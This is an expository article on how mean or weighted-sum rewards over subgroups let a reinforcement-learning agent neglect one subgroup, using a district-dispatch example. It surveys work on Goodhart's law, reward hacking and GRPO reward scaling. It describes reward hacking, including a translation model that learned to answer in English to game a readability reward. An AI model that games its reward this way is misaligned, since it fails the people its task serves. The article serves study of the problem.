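# How averaged subgroup rewards let a reinforcement-learning agent neglect one subgroup, and the objectives that prevent it

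## Reinforcement learning when the reward covers several subgroups

Reinforcement learning methods train a program, called the agent, to make a series of decisions. The agent acts, its environment responds, and a numerical reward scores the outcome. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Often the reward pools results for several subgroups, such as the districts of a city or users with different tastes, and an agent can increase the pooled reward while one subgroup does badly.

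Suppose an agent dispatches a single emergency crew to four districts, A, B, C and D. A district's return is the share of its calls that the crew answers on time. The agent has three available policies, which are rules for deciding what to do next.

| Policy | District A | District B | District C | District D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Lean | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
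| Drop | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

Under Lean the crew spends less time on D and more on the other districts, and under Drop it hardly goes to D. The agent may also use a mixed policy, which chooses at random between two or more behaviours. If it tosses a coin each morning and follows Even on heads and Lean on tails, over many days the crew answers 0.75 of the calls from A, B and C on time, and 0.60 of those from D.

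### Policy, reward and return

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. For the dispatcher, the state is the crew's position and the list of waiting calls, and an action sends the crew somewhere. After each action, the agent receives a reward r = R(s, a). If a district places 20 calls in a day, each call that the crew answers on time earns a reward of 1/20, and each late answer earns 0.

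Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return as the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 if it comes after 17, so discounting favours agents that finish tasks sooner. When the designer knows the length of the task in advance, as with the dispatcher's working day, γ can be 1. The return is then the sum of the rewards. A day with no late answers gives twenty rewards of 1/20, for a return of 1.

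The return G depends partly on chance, so training tries to raise the expected return, J(π) = E[G], the average of G over the possible outcomes when the agent follows the policy π.

The policy is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters, θ, and policy gradient methods shift those parameters in the direction in which the expected return rises. REINFORCE, a simple algorithm of this kind, lets the agent play through one episode (for the dispatcher, a day). For every action a that the agent took in a state s, it then makes this change (the formula is for γ = 1):

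θ ← θ + η · G · ∇ log π_θ(a | s)

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes action a more likely in state s. The return G, counted from that action onwards, scales the update, and η is a small step size. Most versions subtract a baseline from G, for instance the return that the agent usually gets from that state, and multiply by the difference instead. Murphy introduces the baseline to reduce noise in the estimate, but it also makes the update easier to interpret. The dispatcher's returns are never negative, so without a baseline, an action that led to a poor day would still become a little more likely. With a baseline, that action becomes less likely.

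This update uses G as a single number, so it can't account separately for A having a good day and D having a bad one. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand how to combine the districts' results into G.

### From a vector to one number

Before that decision, the natural way to record the reward is as a vector, r = (r_A, r_B, r_C, r_D), with one entry for each subgroup. An on-time answer in A gives the reward (1/20, 0, 0, 0). Researchers developed the mathematics for agents with several goals, such as one running a wind farm that should produce a lot of power and wear out slowly. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) explains it at length. A subgroup's total, G_g, is the sum of its entries over an episode, and the subgroup return is the expected value of that total, J_g(π) = E[G_g]. The numbers in the dispatcher's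 table are subgroup returns.

A designer can get such a vector from one ordinary reward function. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) labels each state with the groups of people it concerns and credits the reward earned there to every group on the label. Unlike the four districts, these groups may overlap, so the same reward can count for several of them at once.

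We can always compare two policies by a single return, but not always by a vector of returns. Lean is better than Even for A and worse for D, so the two rows of the table don't determine which policy is better overall. A scalarisation function u makes them comparable by turning each vector into one number, u(J_1, …, J_K), where K is the number of subgroups. Hayes and colleagues object to the usual practice of fixing this function in advance by trial and error, because engineers then make a trade-off that belongs to the people responsible for the decision, such as the government in their reservoir example.

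Three choices of u matter most for what follows.

- The mean objective gives every subgroup the same weight: (J_1 + … + J_K)/K. For Lean it is (0.80 + 0.80 + 0.80 + 0.50)/4 = 0.725.
- The population-weighted mean is w_1J_1 + … + w_KJ_K, where w_g is subgroup g's share of the users or the data. If A, B and C each place 30 of every 100 calls and D places 10, Lean scores 0.77.
- The minimum is the lowest subgroup return, min(J_1, …, J_K). For Lean it is D's 0.50.

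The population-weighted figure of 0.77 is also the share of all calls in the city that the crew answers on time (24 + 24 + 24 + 5 out of 100). So a designer who gives one point for each on-time answer, regardless of who called, has chosen population weights, perhaps without noticing.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a paper about serving people whose values differ, stresses that u should be applied to the accumulated returns, not to the reward at each time step. In the dispatcher example, one crew answers one call at a time, so at least three of the four entries are zero at every step, and the minimum of each step's reward is zero whatever the agent does. The minimum distinguishes good policies from bad ones only when it is applied to the totals for a whole day. The order makes no difference for the two means, because the average of several sums equals the sum of the averages.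 A designer can therefore give the agent the averaged reward at every step and use any standard algorithm, which is a large part of the appeal of weighted sums, whereas training for the minimum requires additional techniques.

The order of averaging and taking the minimum also matters when a policy chooses actions at random. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with one state and three actions, whose rewards are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Always taking the first action, or always the second, gives one component no reward, and always taking the third gives each component 1 per step. Choosing between the first and second with equal probability gives each component an average of 1.5 per step, so this mixed policy has a higher minimum average reward than always taking any single action.

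If the agent instead tosses its coin only once and keeps to the result for the whole episode, the expected returns stay the same, but in every episode one component gets nothing. Hayes and colleagues distinguish two ways of judging this: apply u to the expected returns, or apply u to each episode's returns and then take the expectation. The first suits a commuter with a flexible employer, because early days make up for late ones, while the second suits a patient who will undergo a treatment only once. Because J_g is an expectation, an objective built from subgroup returns measures a district's service over many days, and a good value doesn't guarantee good service on any particular day. Randomising is also sometimes unacceptable. Hayes and colleagues mention a reservoir policy with some chance of opening the gates and draining the lake, which would be a catastrophe for the nearby town however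 well the other outcomes scored.

Some policies can be compared without a scalarisation function. If one policy is at least as good as another for every subgroup and better for at least one, it is better on any sensible view. The Pareto frontier is the set of achievable combinations of subgroup returns that remain after discarding the worse policy in every such comparison. On the frontier, no subgroup's return can rise unless another's falls.

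Even, Lean and Drop all lie on the frontier. Even serves D better than any other available policy, and Drop serves A, B and C best. Lean is on the frontier because no mixture of Even and Drop does at least as well for every subgroup. The mixture that matches Lean's 0.80 for A, B and C follows Even on 60% of days and Drop on 40%, but it gives D only 0.46, against Lean's 0.50, so it is wasteful. Mixtures of Even and Lean, or of Lean and Drop, also lie on the frontier.

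Policies on the frontier can't be improved for one subgroup without hurting another, but there are usually many of them, and the designer still has to choose one. Changing the weights in a weighted sum moves its optimum from one point on the frontier to another. Park and colleagues point out that the designer usually doesn't know the frontier's shape beforehand, and so can't predict from reasonable-looking weights how any one subgroup will fare.

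### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measured objective used in place of the true objective, which is what the designer wants. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, this means that training on a proxy tends to improve the true objective at first, but after some point more training makes it worse.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this rise and fall in simulation and found a drop in the true reward in 19.3% of their experiments. Their environments were small (grids, trees and randomly generated decision problems), and they made each proxy by blending the true reward with a second, randomly drawn one. The effect was common under those conditions, but the figure is not an estimate of how often it happens in deployed systems.

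Whether the mean is a proxy depends on the designer's goal. If a city cares only about the citywide share of on-time answers, wherever they occur, then the population-weighted mean is its true goal, and it has accepted that the return in D may be low. If the city wants every district to have a working service, the mean is a proxy for that goal.

The gap can also go unnoticed because nobody has defined the subgroups. Hayes and colleagues imagine an agent that controls traffic in part of a city, with pollution as a single objective. The problem is noticed only when someone maps the results and sees relatively high pollution around a school. Hayes and colleagues' remedy is to split the objective into one part for the whole area and another for sensitive places such as schools and hospitals.

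### Where subgroups occur

Subgroups arise in three kinds of setting: people whom an agent serves, tasks on which it trains together, and annotators who disagree.

Police dispatch is an example of the first. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Joint Police Patrol and Dispatch*, Repasky, Wang and Xie (2024) trained agents in simulation to decide where patrol cars drive and which car answers each call. Some scenarios were based on real calls for service. They describe how Atlanta's police divide the city into six zones and each zone into beats, usually with one patroller per beat. Their basic reward is the negative sum of response times, each measured as the wait before dispatch plus the travel time. Calls that drop out of a full queue incur a further penalty of twice their waiting time.

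This reward penalizes a minute of delay equally in every beat, so a beat with many calls counts more in the total than a quiet one. The beats also compete for cars, because sending a car across a boundary leaves its own beat uncovered, while keeping it there may mean a long drive for the car responsible for the call. Repasky and colleagues report that explicitly including equity in the reward produced more balanced responses to groups of different sizes.

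When the subgroups are people, how finely to divide them also matters. Eaton and colleagues note that good results for each racial group, for example, do not guarantee good results for groups defined by both race and gender. With d ways of grouping people, there are 2^d such intersections, or 1,024 for ten groupings.

When one agent is trained on several tasks together, each task is a subgroup. Murphy uses "multi-task" for tasks that differ in how the environment behaves as well as in what it rewards. Hayes and colleagues discuss a milder case under the same heading, a network that Schaul and colleagues built in 2015 to estimate returns for many goals at once. In that case, a subgroup return is the agent's result on one goal. A low return isn't unfair to anyone, but it means the agent cannot do part of its job.

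To train a language model on human judgements, a developer asks people to compare pairs of answers, fits a reward model (a network that scores answers) to their choices, and uses its scores as the reward. Some of these annotators want short answers, while others want detail. A single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons gives each answer one score, which cannot be high for the annotators who like brevity and low for those who want detail. Fitting a system to people with such differing values is called *pluralistic alignment*, and *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* proposes vector rewards as a tool for it.

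## When raising the average means giving up one subgroup

Drop has the highest mean of the dispatcher's three policies. It scores (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.10)/4 = 0.7375, compared with 0.725 for Lean and 0.70 for Even. If training on the mean objective finds the policy with the highest mean, the crew will answer only one in ten calls from D on time.

D may do well for most of the training run. Suppose the untrained agent answers 30% of calls on time in every district, because it often leaves the crew idle or sends it the wrong way. Training first removes this waste, which brings the agent to Even, and then shifts the crew's time away from D.

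| Stage | A, B and C (each) | D | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Even | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Lean | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| Drop | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.7375 |

Up to Even, D's return rises exactly as fast as the mean, so the mean is an accurate guide to D's progress. After Even, the mean gains another 0.0375, less than a tenth of its total improvement, while D's return falls by 0.60. On a chart of the mean, the period that ruins the service in D looks like the end of a successful run, when improvement normally slows.

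### How gains elsewhere pay for the loss

A change from policy π to policy π′ that hurts D raises the mean whenever the other subgroups' summed gains exceed D's loss:

Σ_{g≠D} [J_g(π′) − J_g(π)] > J_D(π) − J_D(π′)

From Even to Drop, the other three districts gain a total of 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 and D loses 0.60. Between Even and Lean, the other districts together gain 1.5 points for each point D loses (0.30 for 0.20), and between Lean and Drop they gain 1.125 (0.45 for 0.40). With equal weights, the mean rises as long as this ratio is above 1. This is true however badly D is already doing, because taking D from 0.20 to 0.10 lowers the mean as much as taking it from 0.70 to 0.60.

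A large loss in one subgroup is easier to outweigh when there are more subgroups. With four districts, the other three must gain more than 0.20 each, on average, to outweigh a loss of 0.60 in D. With 100 districts, the other 99 need to gain only a little over 0.006 each, which could easily be mistaken for noise in any one of them.

If returns lie between 0 and 1, D's return can fall by at most 1, so abandoning D lowers the mean over K subgroups by at most 1/K. That limit is 0.25 for four subgroups and 0.01 for a hundred. The population-weighted mean can fall by at most D's share of the users, so if D makes up 2% of them, its complete collapse lowers that mean by at most 0.02.

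### Giving D more weight

The obvious fix is to raise D's weight. Let D have weight w and A, B and C have weight (1 − w)/3 each. The scores are then 0.70 for Even whatever w is, 0.80 − 0.30w for Lean, and 0.95 − 0.85w for Drop.

| Weight w on D | Even | Lean | Drop | D's return under the best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.865 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.725 | 0.7375 | 0.10 |
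| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.695 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

Drop scores highest when w is below 0.273, Lean when w is between 0.273 and 0.333, and Even when w is above 0.333. In a city where D places 10 of every 100 calls, the population-weighted mean uses a w of 0.10, and Drop leads Even by 0.165, far more than under equal weights.

As w rises, D's return stays at 0.10 at first, then jumps to 0.50 and later to 0.70. These jumps come from the geometry of the problem, which Karwowski and colleagues describe using occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure records how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners belong to policies that never randomise. Every expected return is a linear function on this solid, so the achievable combinations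 of subgroup returns also form a polytope (for the dispatcher's three policies and their mixtures, a triangle). A weighted sum of those returns always reaches its maximum at a corner, though other points may tie with it. A small change in the weights usually leaves the best corner the same, but the optimum jumps to a neighbouring corner once the weights change enough for that corner's weighted sum to catch up.

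Park and colleagues prove that the best achievable score is piecewise linear in the weights. For the dispatcher, its graph has three straight pieces that meet at w = 0.273 and w = 0.333. The slope of each piece is D's return minus that of the other districts: −0.85 under Drop, −0.30 under Lean and 0 under Even.

Suppose the city wants at least 0.60 for D and, subject to that, the best service elsewhere. The best choice is the daily coin toss between Even and Lean, but no value of w makes it the only top-scoring policy. At w = 1/3 it scores 0.70, but so do Even, Lean and every other mixture of the two, so the training objective doesn't favor the coin toss over the others. Methods that enforce a minimum for D avoid this problem by adjusting the weight during training.

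The thresholds also shift when the returns change. If Drop answered every call from A, B and C on time instead of 95% of them, Drop would win up to w = 0.333, and Lean would never be the sole winner. A designer who had picked w = 0.30 to get Lean would get Drop instead.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a starker example of a small change in the reward having a large effect on behaviour. An agent can earn a large reward M at its final goal, but it must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy also gives a reward of M/20 at a state that is useful only as a step towards the goal, the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays in that state for ever.

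### When the mean is harmless

Raising the average doesn't require giving up a subgroup if the policy can treat each subgroup separately. Suppose each district has its own crew, whose policy affects only that district's return. If D's return were below its maximum, the agent could raise the mean by improving the policy of D's crew and leaving the others unchanged. The policy with the highest mean therefore has the highest J_g for every subgroup, so it is also the best policy for any positive weights, and the Pareto frontier is a single point.

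So a sacrifice requires the subgroups to share something. The dispatcher's districts share a resource, the crew's time. Annotators who prefer brief answers and annotators who prefer detailed ones share an action, because a language model gives one answer to a prompt and it can't be both. Tasks may share a network that is too small to do all of them well. Even without these limits, subgroups share a finite amount of training, so an agent whose training stops early may have improved mostly on the subgroups that were easy to learn.

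A parallel result holds in supervised learning, where a model learns to predict labels from a fixed set of examples. In *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary training, which minimises the average loss (a measure of prediction error), with minimax training, which minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss. They proved that ordinary training does as well as minimax training for the worst-off group if the features reveal which group each example belongs to and the class of models is expressive enough to use one model for one group and another for the rest.

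The proof is by contradiction. Suppose ordinary training produced a model that did worse on some group than the best model for that group. A composite model could check whether an example belongs to the group, then apply the group's best model if it does and the original model otherwise. By assumption, this composite is in the class, and its average loss is lower, so the original model didn't minimise the average loss.

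Singh and colleagues then tested the claim on 36 combinations of dataset and grouping, drawn from census, medical, credit and similar records, with the group included among the features. They checked whether the worst-off group did worse under ordinary training than under minimax training by 0.01 or more. Using log loss on the training data, they could rule out such a shortfall for random forests, neural networks, linear support vector classifiers and decision trees of depth 8, but not for logistic regression. Using accuracy, they found the two kinds of training equivalent for decision trees of depths 4 and 8, but couldn't establish equivalence at depth 2, where the trees are least expressive.

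The theorem supports a stronger conclusion than the experiments do. The minimax algorithm has no convergence guarantee for non-convex losses, and the neural networks trained with it had markedly low accuracy, so ordinary training may have done better in some comparisons only because the minimax networks were badly trained. The linear classifiers passed even though they are not expressive, which suggests the same problem. Singh and colleagues also assume that the training data represent the world correctly, and they mention earlier experiments in which the two methods differed on groups defined by the labels.

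The analogy with reinforcement learning is only partial. Predictions don't use up a shared resource, so improving the prediction for one person never requires worsening it for another. The dispatcher meets something like both conditions, since the state includes the district of every waiting call and the designer can make the network as large as necessary. But the composite policy, which follows A's best policy for calls from A and D's best policy for calls from D, would need the crew in two places at once. The training data also differ, because an agent collects its own data, so if it stops visiting D, it also stops learning about D.

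The parallel is much closer for annotators. A sufficiently large model can write briefly for some users and at length for others if their prompts show which they prefer, so maximising the average sacrifices nobody. But when a prompt gives no sign of the user's preference, everyone who sends it gets answers from the same distribution, however large the model is.

### Whether the neglect is a Goodhart failure

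Utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. If every on-time answer does the same amount of good and the districts place equally many calls, the policy with the highest mean also has the highest total, so by this standard Drop is the right policy. Out of 400 calls, 100 from each district, the crew answers 295 on time under Drop and 280 under Even, so choosing Even to protect D means fifteen more late answers. A utilitarian can add that someone who had to choose a policy before learning where they would live, with an equal chance of each district, would have the best odds of an on-time answer under Drop. On this view, the mean is the right measure, and a designer should not override it to protect D.

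This defence assumes that the districts are equal in size. If they differ, a utilitarian should use the population-weighted mean, which corresponds to the total, rather than the equal-weight mean. The defence also assumes that the share of on-time answers is a good measure of welfare, which it may not be. If a district's welfare were the square root of that share, so that an improvement mattered most where service was worst, average welfare would be 0.837 under Even, 0.848 under Lean and 0.810 under Drop, and a utilitarian would choose Lean.

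A designer who meant "serve everyone" would have a more basic objection, that the gains all go to A, B and C and nothing compensates the people in D who wait. This designer used the mean as a proxy for that goal, and the training run follows the pattern Goodhart's law predicts. If we measure the goal by the lowest subgroup return, it rises from 0.30 to 0.70, then falls to 0.50 and 0.10, while the mean rises throughout.

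*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) defines an AI as misaligned when it chooses its behaviour using a reward function that differs from "the true welfare of relevant humans". The utilitarian and the other designer could both accept this definition, but it leaves open how to combine the welfare of people whose interests conflict, which is what they disagree about. In a particular case, showing the designer all four returns instead of the mean may be enough to find out whether they wanted to maximize the mean. If they see the 0.10 for D and still approve Drop, they did.

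### Hackable rewards

The mathematical work on proxies takes the true objective as given and asks when optimising the proxy can make the true objective worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite ways:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If the proxy is the mean and the true objective gives D a weight of 0.40, Drop scores higher than Even under the proxy (0.7375 against 0.70) but lower under the true objective (0.61 against 0.70). This reversal makes the proxy and the true objective a hackable pair.

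Their example of a cleaning robot is close to the dispatcher's problem. The robot can clean any subset of three rooms, and its reward is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, but the proxy assigns 1 to each. Cleaning the attic and bedroom then earns a proxy reward of 2, while cleaning only the kitchen earns 1, even though the kitchen is worth 3 and the other two rooms together are worth 2.5. The proxy includes the kitchen, but the two less valuable rooms outweigh it. If the kitchen were worth 2, the equal weights would be harmless, because a set of rooms with a higher proxy score would always be worth more than one with a lower score.

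A proxy can also be harmless when it leaves a room out. Suppose all three rooms are worth 1. If the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom, it never gives a higher score to a set of cleaned rooms that is worth less. If it counts only the attic, it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth more.

These harmless cases depend on the robot having only eight fixed choices. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including those that randomise, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The argument is simplest for agents that can choose between two policies at the start and stick with the choice. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same return. Take one policy that is best under both and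 one that is worst under both. Varying the probability of choosing the best policy produces every score in between. Now take any policy π. If π scores the same as a mixture with a 60% chance of the best policy under the first reward, but a 40% chance under the second, then the 50% mixture is worse than π under the first and better under the second, so the rewards are hackable. To avoid this, every policy must match the same mixture under both rewards, so the two rewards rank all policies alike.

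*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* extends the result to the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the optimum, and to nearly deterministic policies, so considering only good policies doesn't help. For a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues found that a non-hackable proxy with a different ranking always exists, but their theorem lacked a condition. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper about agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment, shows that the theorem also requires that the policies' occupancy measures not all lie on one line. The dispatcher illustrates why. If the agent can only choose how often to follow Drop instead of Even, its options lie on a line, and each subgroup's return either rises or falls along the whole line. A's return rises with the mean, while D's falls.

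*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition canonical but "particularly strict", and Skalse and colleagues agree. One reversed pair anywhere makes the rewards hackable, even if training would never come near either policy, so hackability alone is weak evidence of what an agent will do. For the dispatcher, though, training does come near the reversed pair, and Drop is the policy that maximises the proxy. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring reversals in which the true objective changes by less than some margin. With D's own return as the true objective, the reversal between Even and Drop would still count at any margin below 0.60.

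The theorem doesn't apply when a designer's objective is the minimum of several returns. It compares ordinary reward functions, whose returns are linear in the occupancy measure, and the minimum isn't linear. The mean and the minimum still fit the definition, because they rank Even and Drop in opposite ways.

### The geometry of the fall

Hackability doesn't depend on how training proceeds, but Karwowski and colleagues trace the path that training takes through the polytope of occupancy measures. In the interior, the agent can move straight in the direction of the proxy reward, and the true return also rises if the true reward points less than 90° away from that direction. When the path meets a face of the polytope, it has to continue along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. That direction may be more than 90° from the true reward, in which case the true return falls.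 The same can happen at each further face. For the dispatcher, removing waste corresponds to the interior, where every district can gain at once, and the path reaches the boundary at Even.

The risk is greater when the angle between the mean reward and D's reward is large, and averaging over many subgroups can make it large. Suppose the K subgroup rewards are vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, as when each state and action rewards only one subgroup. The angle between their mean and any one of them then has cosine 1/√K, so it is 60° for four subgroups and 84° for a hundred. Karwowski and colleagues measure the angle after projecting the rewards onto the space that the polytope occupies, which can change these values.

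They use this picture to derive a rule for stopping early. The designer supplies an upper bound θ on the angle between proxy and true reward, and training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. The same geometry applies to the dispatcher's vector of four returns, where equal weights form a vector of length 0.5. The mean gains 0.40 over a distance of 0.80 from the untrained agent to Even, or 0.5 per unit. It gains only 0.025 over a distance of 0.265 from Even to Lean, or 0.094 per unit. Training may continue past Even only if 0.5 sin θ is at most 0.094, so the designer has to be sure that the true weights lie within about 11° of equal weights. The weights at which Even and Lean tie, with 1/3 on D, lie at exactly that angle.

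In Karwowski and colleagues' simulations, the rule prevented every fall in the true return but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. A city whose true goal was the mean would likewise lose 0.0375 by stopping at Even.

A commenter on Karwowski and colleagues' summary of the paper argued that Goodhart's law is a problem of generalisation, and that the paper wrongly treats it as one of approximation. If a proxy stays within ε of the true objective everywhere, optimising the proxy leaves the true objective at most 2ε below its maximum. In the standard examples of Goodhart's law, the proxy fails completely once behaviour changes, as when the British in India paid for dead snakes and people began to farm them. A co-author replied that two rewards can look close on the states a policy currently visits and still be far apart by the paper's measure, which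 weights all states and actions equally.

The objection fits the dispatcher well if the true objective is the minimum. The mean and the minimum are equal for the untrained agent and again at Even, so a designer who compared them during that part of training would conclude that the mean was a perfect proxy for the minimum. At Drop they differ by 0.64. Unlike the snake bounty, the mean still measures the same thing as before. It includes D's 0.10 correctly, so better data about D would not change the result.

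### Components left out of the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes fewer than L of them. All the attributes draw on a common resource, so once that resource is fully used, none can rise unless another falls. If optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could lower it further, use the freed resource to raise an included attribute, and score higher.

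They illustrate this with a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement. Overall utility rises, levels off and then falls, and the same happens with every other pair of attributes.

Driving an attribute to its minimum may cause only a limited loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can grow without limit if two further conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This happens, for example, when each increase in an attribute brings less benefit and requires giving up more of the others. Second, some attribute that the objective leaves out must be able to fall far enough. A district's return can't fall below zero, so the dispatcher's loss is limited.

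The mean objective includes D, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. If D were left out, its weight would be zero, and any gain elsewhere would justify any loss in D. The agent would withdraw the crew's last visits to D if that raised A's return by 0.001. When D has weight w, by the exchange rate from earlier, taking a point from D raises the objective only if the other three districts gain more than 3w/(1 − w) points in total. At equal weights that threshold is 1, and D keeps its last 0.10 in the example because no available policy that takes it gives the others more than 0.10.

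As subgroups multiply, this protection weakens, and with a hundred of them D is nearly as exposed as if the reward omitted it.

The repairs also differ, since a designer who left D out of the objective can add it, while one who included D but let it be outweighed has to change its weight or the rule that combines the returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that keeps every attribute the proxy omits at its starting value. In their model, any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility. The dispatcher could do the equivalent by reaching Even and then accepting only policies that keep D at 0.70. Among Even, Lean, Drop and their mixtures, only Even meets that condition.

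## How training entrenches the neglect, and what the logs show

Drop has the highest mean, so even an algorithm that maximised the mean perfectly would abandon D. But training can also leave a subgroup behind when doing so doesn't raise the mean. Suppose each district has its own crew, one neural network directs all four, and training ends with returns of 0.95 for A, B and C and 0.30 for D. Neglecting D doesn't raise the mean here, because its crew can't be sent to another district, so the low return shows that the agent never learned to serve D well.

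We can tell the two cases apart by checking whether any available policy does better for D without lowering another return. If one does, the trained policy is off the Pareto frontier, and the learning process is at least partly responsible for the neglect. If none does, a better optimiser won't help D, and the objective has to change.

### Rewards on different scales

Adding up several rewards also adds up their gradients. If the dispatcher's software scored a perfect day as 1 in D and as 100 in each other district, D would in effect have a weight of 1/301. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) traces work on such differences in reward scale back to van Hasselt and colleagues, who in 2016 rescaled an agent's learning targets during training so that it could handle values of very different sizes.

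It has come back with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm for training language models. For each prompt, GRPO samples several answers, called a rollout set here, and scores them. It then subtracts the set's average score from each answer's score and divides by the set's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, which replaces the return G in the policy gradient update. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them first and standardise the totals:

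A_j = (R_j − mean(R)) / std(R), where R_j = r_{1,j} + … + r_{K,j}

In most of the experiments below, the rewards measure different qualities of an answer, such as correctness and length. The formula is the same if each reward comes from a model of a different set of annotators.

Ichihara and colleagues proved that in a large rollout set, the advantage correlates most strongly with the most variable reward. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is σ_i/σ, where σ_i is that reward's standard deviation and σ is the standard deviation of the total. With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Dividing by σ doesn't correct this, because it scales both rewards by the same factor.

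*Two is better than one* (2026) measured the effect in the gradient. It combined a reward between 0 and 1 with a "self-certainty" reward on a different scale. Adding the two rewards before standardising them made self-certainty contribute roughly ten times as much as the other reward to the gradient for each token, and reduced accuracy.

The obvious repair is to standardise each reward separately and add the results. Ichihara and colleagues call this MO-GRPO. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) use the same idea in *GDPO*, but also normalise over the whole batch.

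Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on a choice among 50 actions. Each action had a fixed underlying value, and each of three rewards equaled that value plus noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The second reward also had a tenth of the first subtracted from it. On average, all three rewards rank the actions identically, so an agent could improve all three at once. GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, and this neglect came from the learning process rather than from a conflict between the rewards. MO-GRPO improved all three.

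Their translation experiment is harder to read. They trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy (BLEURT) and another for readability. These are the test scores for Llama-3.2-3B:

| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.32 |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.35 |

The GRPO-trained model had learned to answer in English, which scored highly on the readability measure because the text contained no difficult Japanese words. An automated judge preferred its output to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. But GRPO reached the highest summed reward, both here and with the two other base models. The sum therefore favored giving up accuracy for readability, much as the mean favored Drop. MO-GRPO helped by changing how much each reward counted.

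Designers don't always want rewards to have equal influence. When Ichihara and colleagues combined a general quality reward with a conflicting length reward, training with MO-GRPO barely changed Qwen2.5-3B's scores. Quality went from 5.55 to 5.51, and the length score went from 0.42 to 0.44. They consider this the right outcome for two conflicting rewards of equal importance, but a developer who cared mostly about quality would disagree.

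Adding the rewards before standardising them also discards information. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that GRPO can't distinguish two answers with equal totals, even if their individual rewards differ. An answer that scores 1 with annotators who like brevity and 0 with those who like detail gets the same advantage as one with the scores reversed. Standardising each reward separately often restores the difference, but not when two rewards are exact opposites. If three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, the standardised scores are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which cancel when added. Liu and colleagues use this example but wrongly state that their method produces non-zero advantages.

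*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes another problem that nearly opposed rewards cause for the usual method. Suppose one answer scores 0.90 and 0.10 with two sets of annotators, and another scores 0.10 and 0.91. The totals are 1.00 and 1.01. GRPO divides each total's difference from the mean by their tiny standard deviation, which gives the answers advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It therefore weights a difference of 0.01, which may be noise, as heavily as a clear preference.

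Standardising each reward separately can also magnify small differences when most answers tie on one reward. If seven of eight answers score 0 and one scores 1, the seven get −0.35 and the other gets 2.47. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses ranks instead, which keeps the values between −1 and 1. The tied answers are still slightly negative, at −0.14.

How quickly a reward improves matters as well as its size. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) argues that a reward for correct formatting can reach its maximum early and then overwhelm the reward for accuracy. With GRPO, this can only happen while the format reward still varies within a rollout set. Once every answer in the set earns it, subtracting the average removes it.

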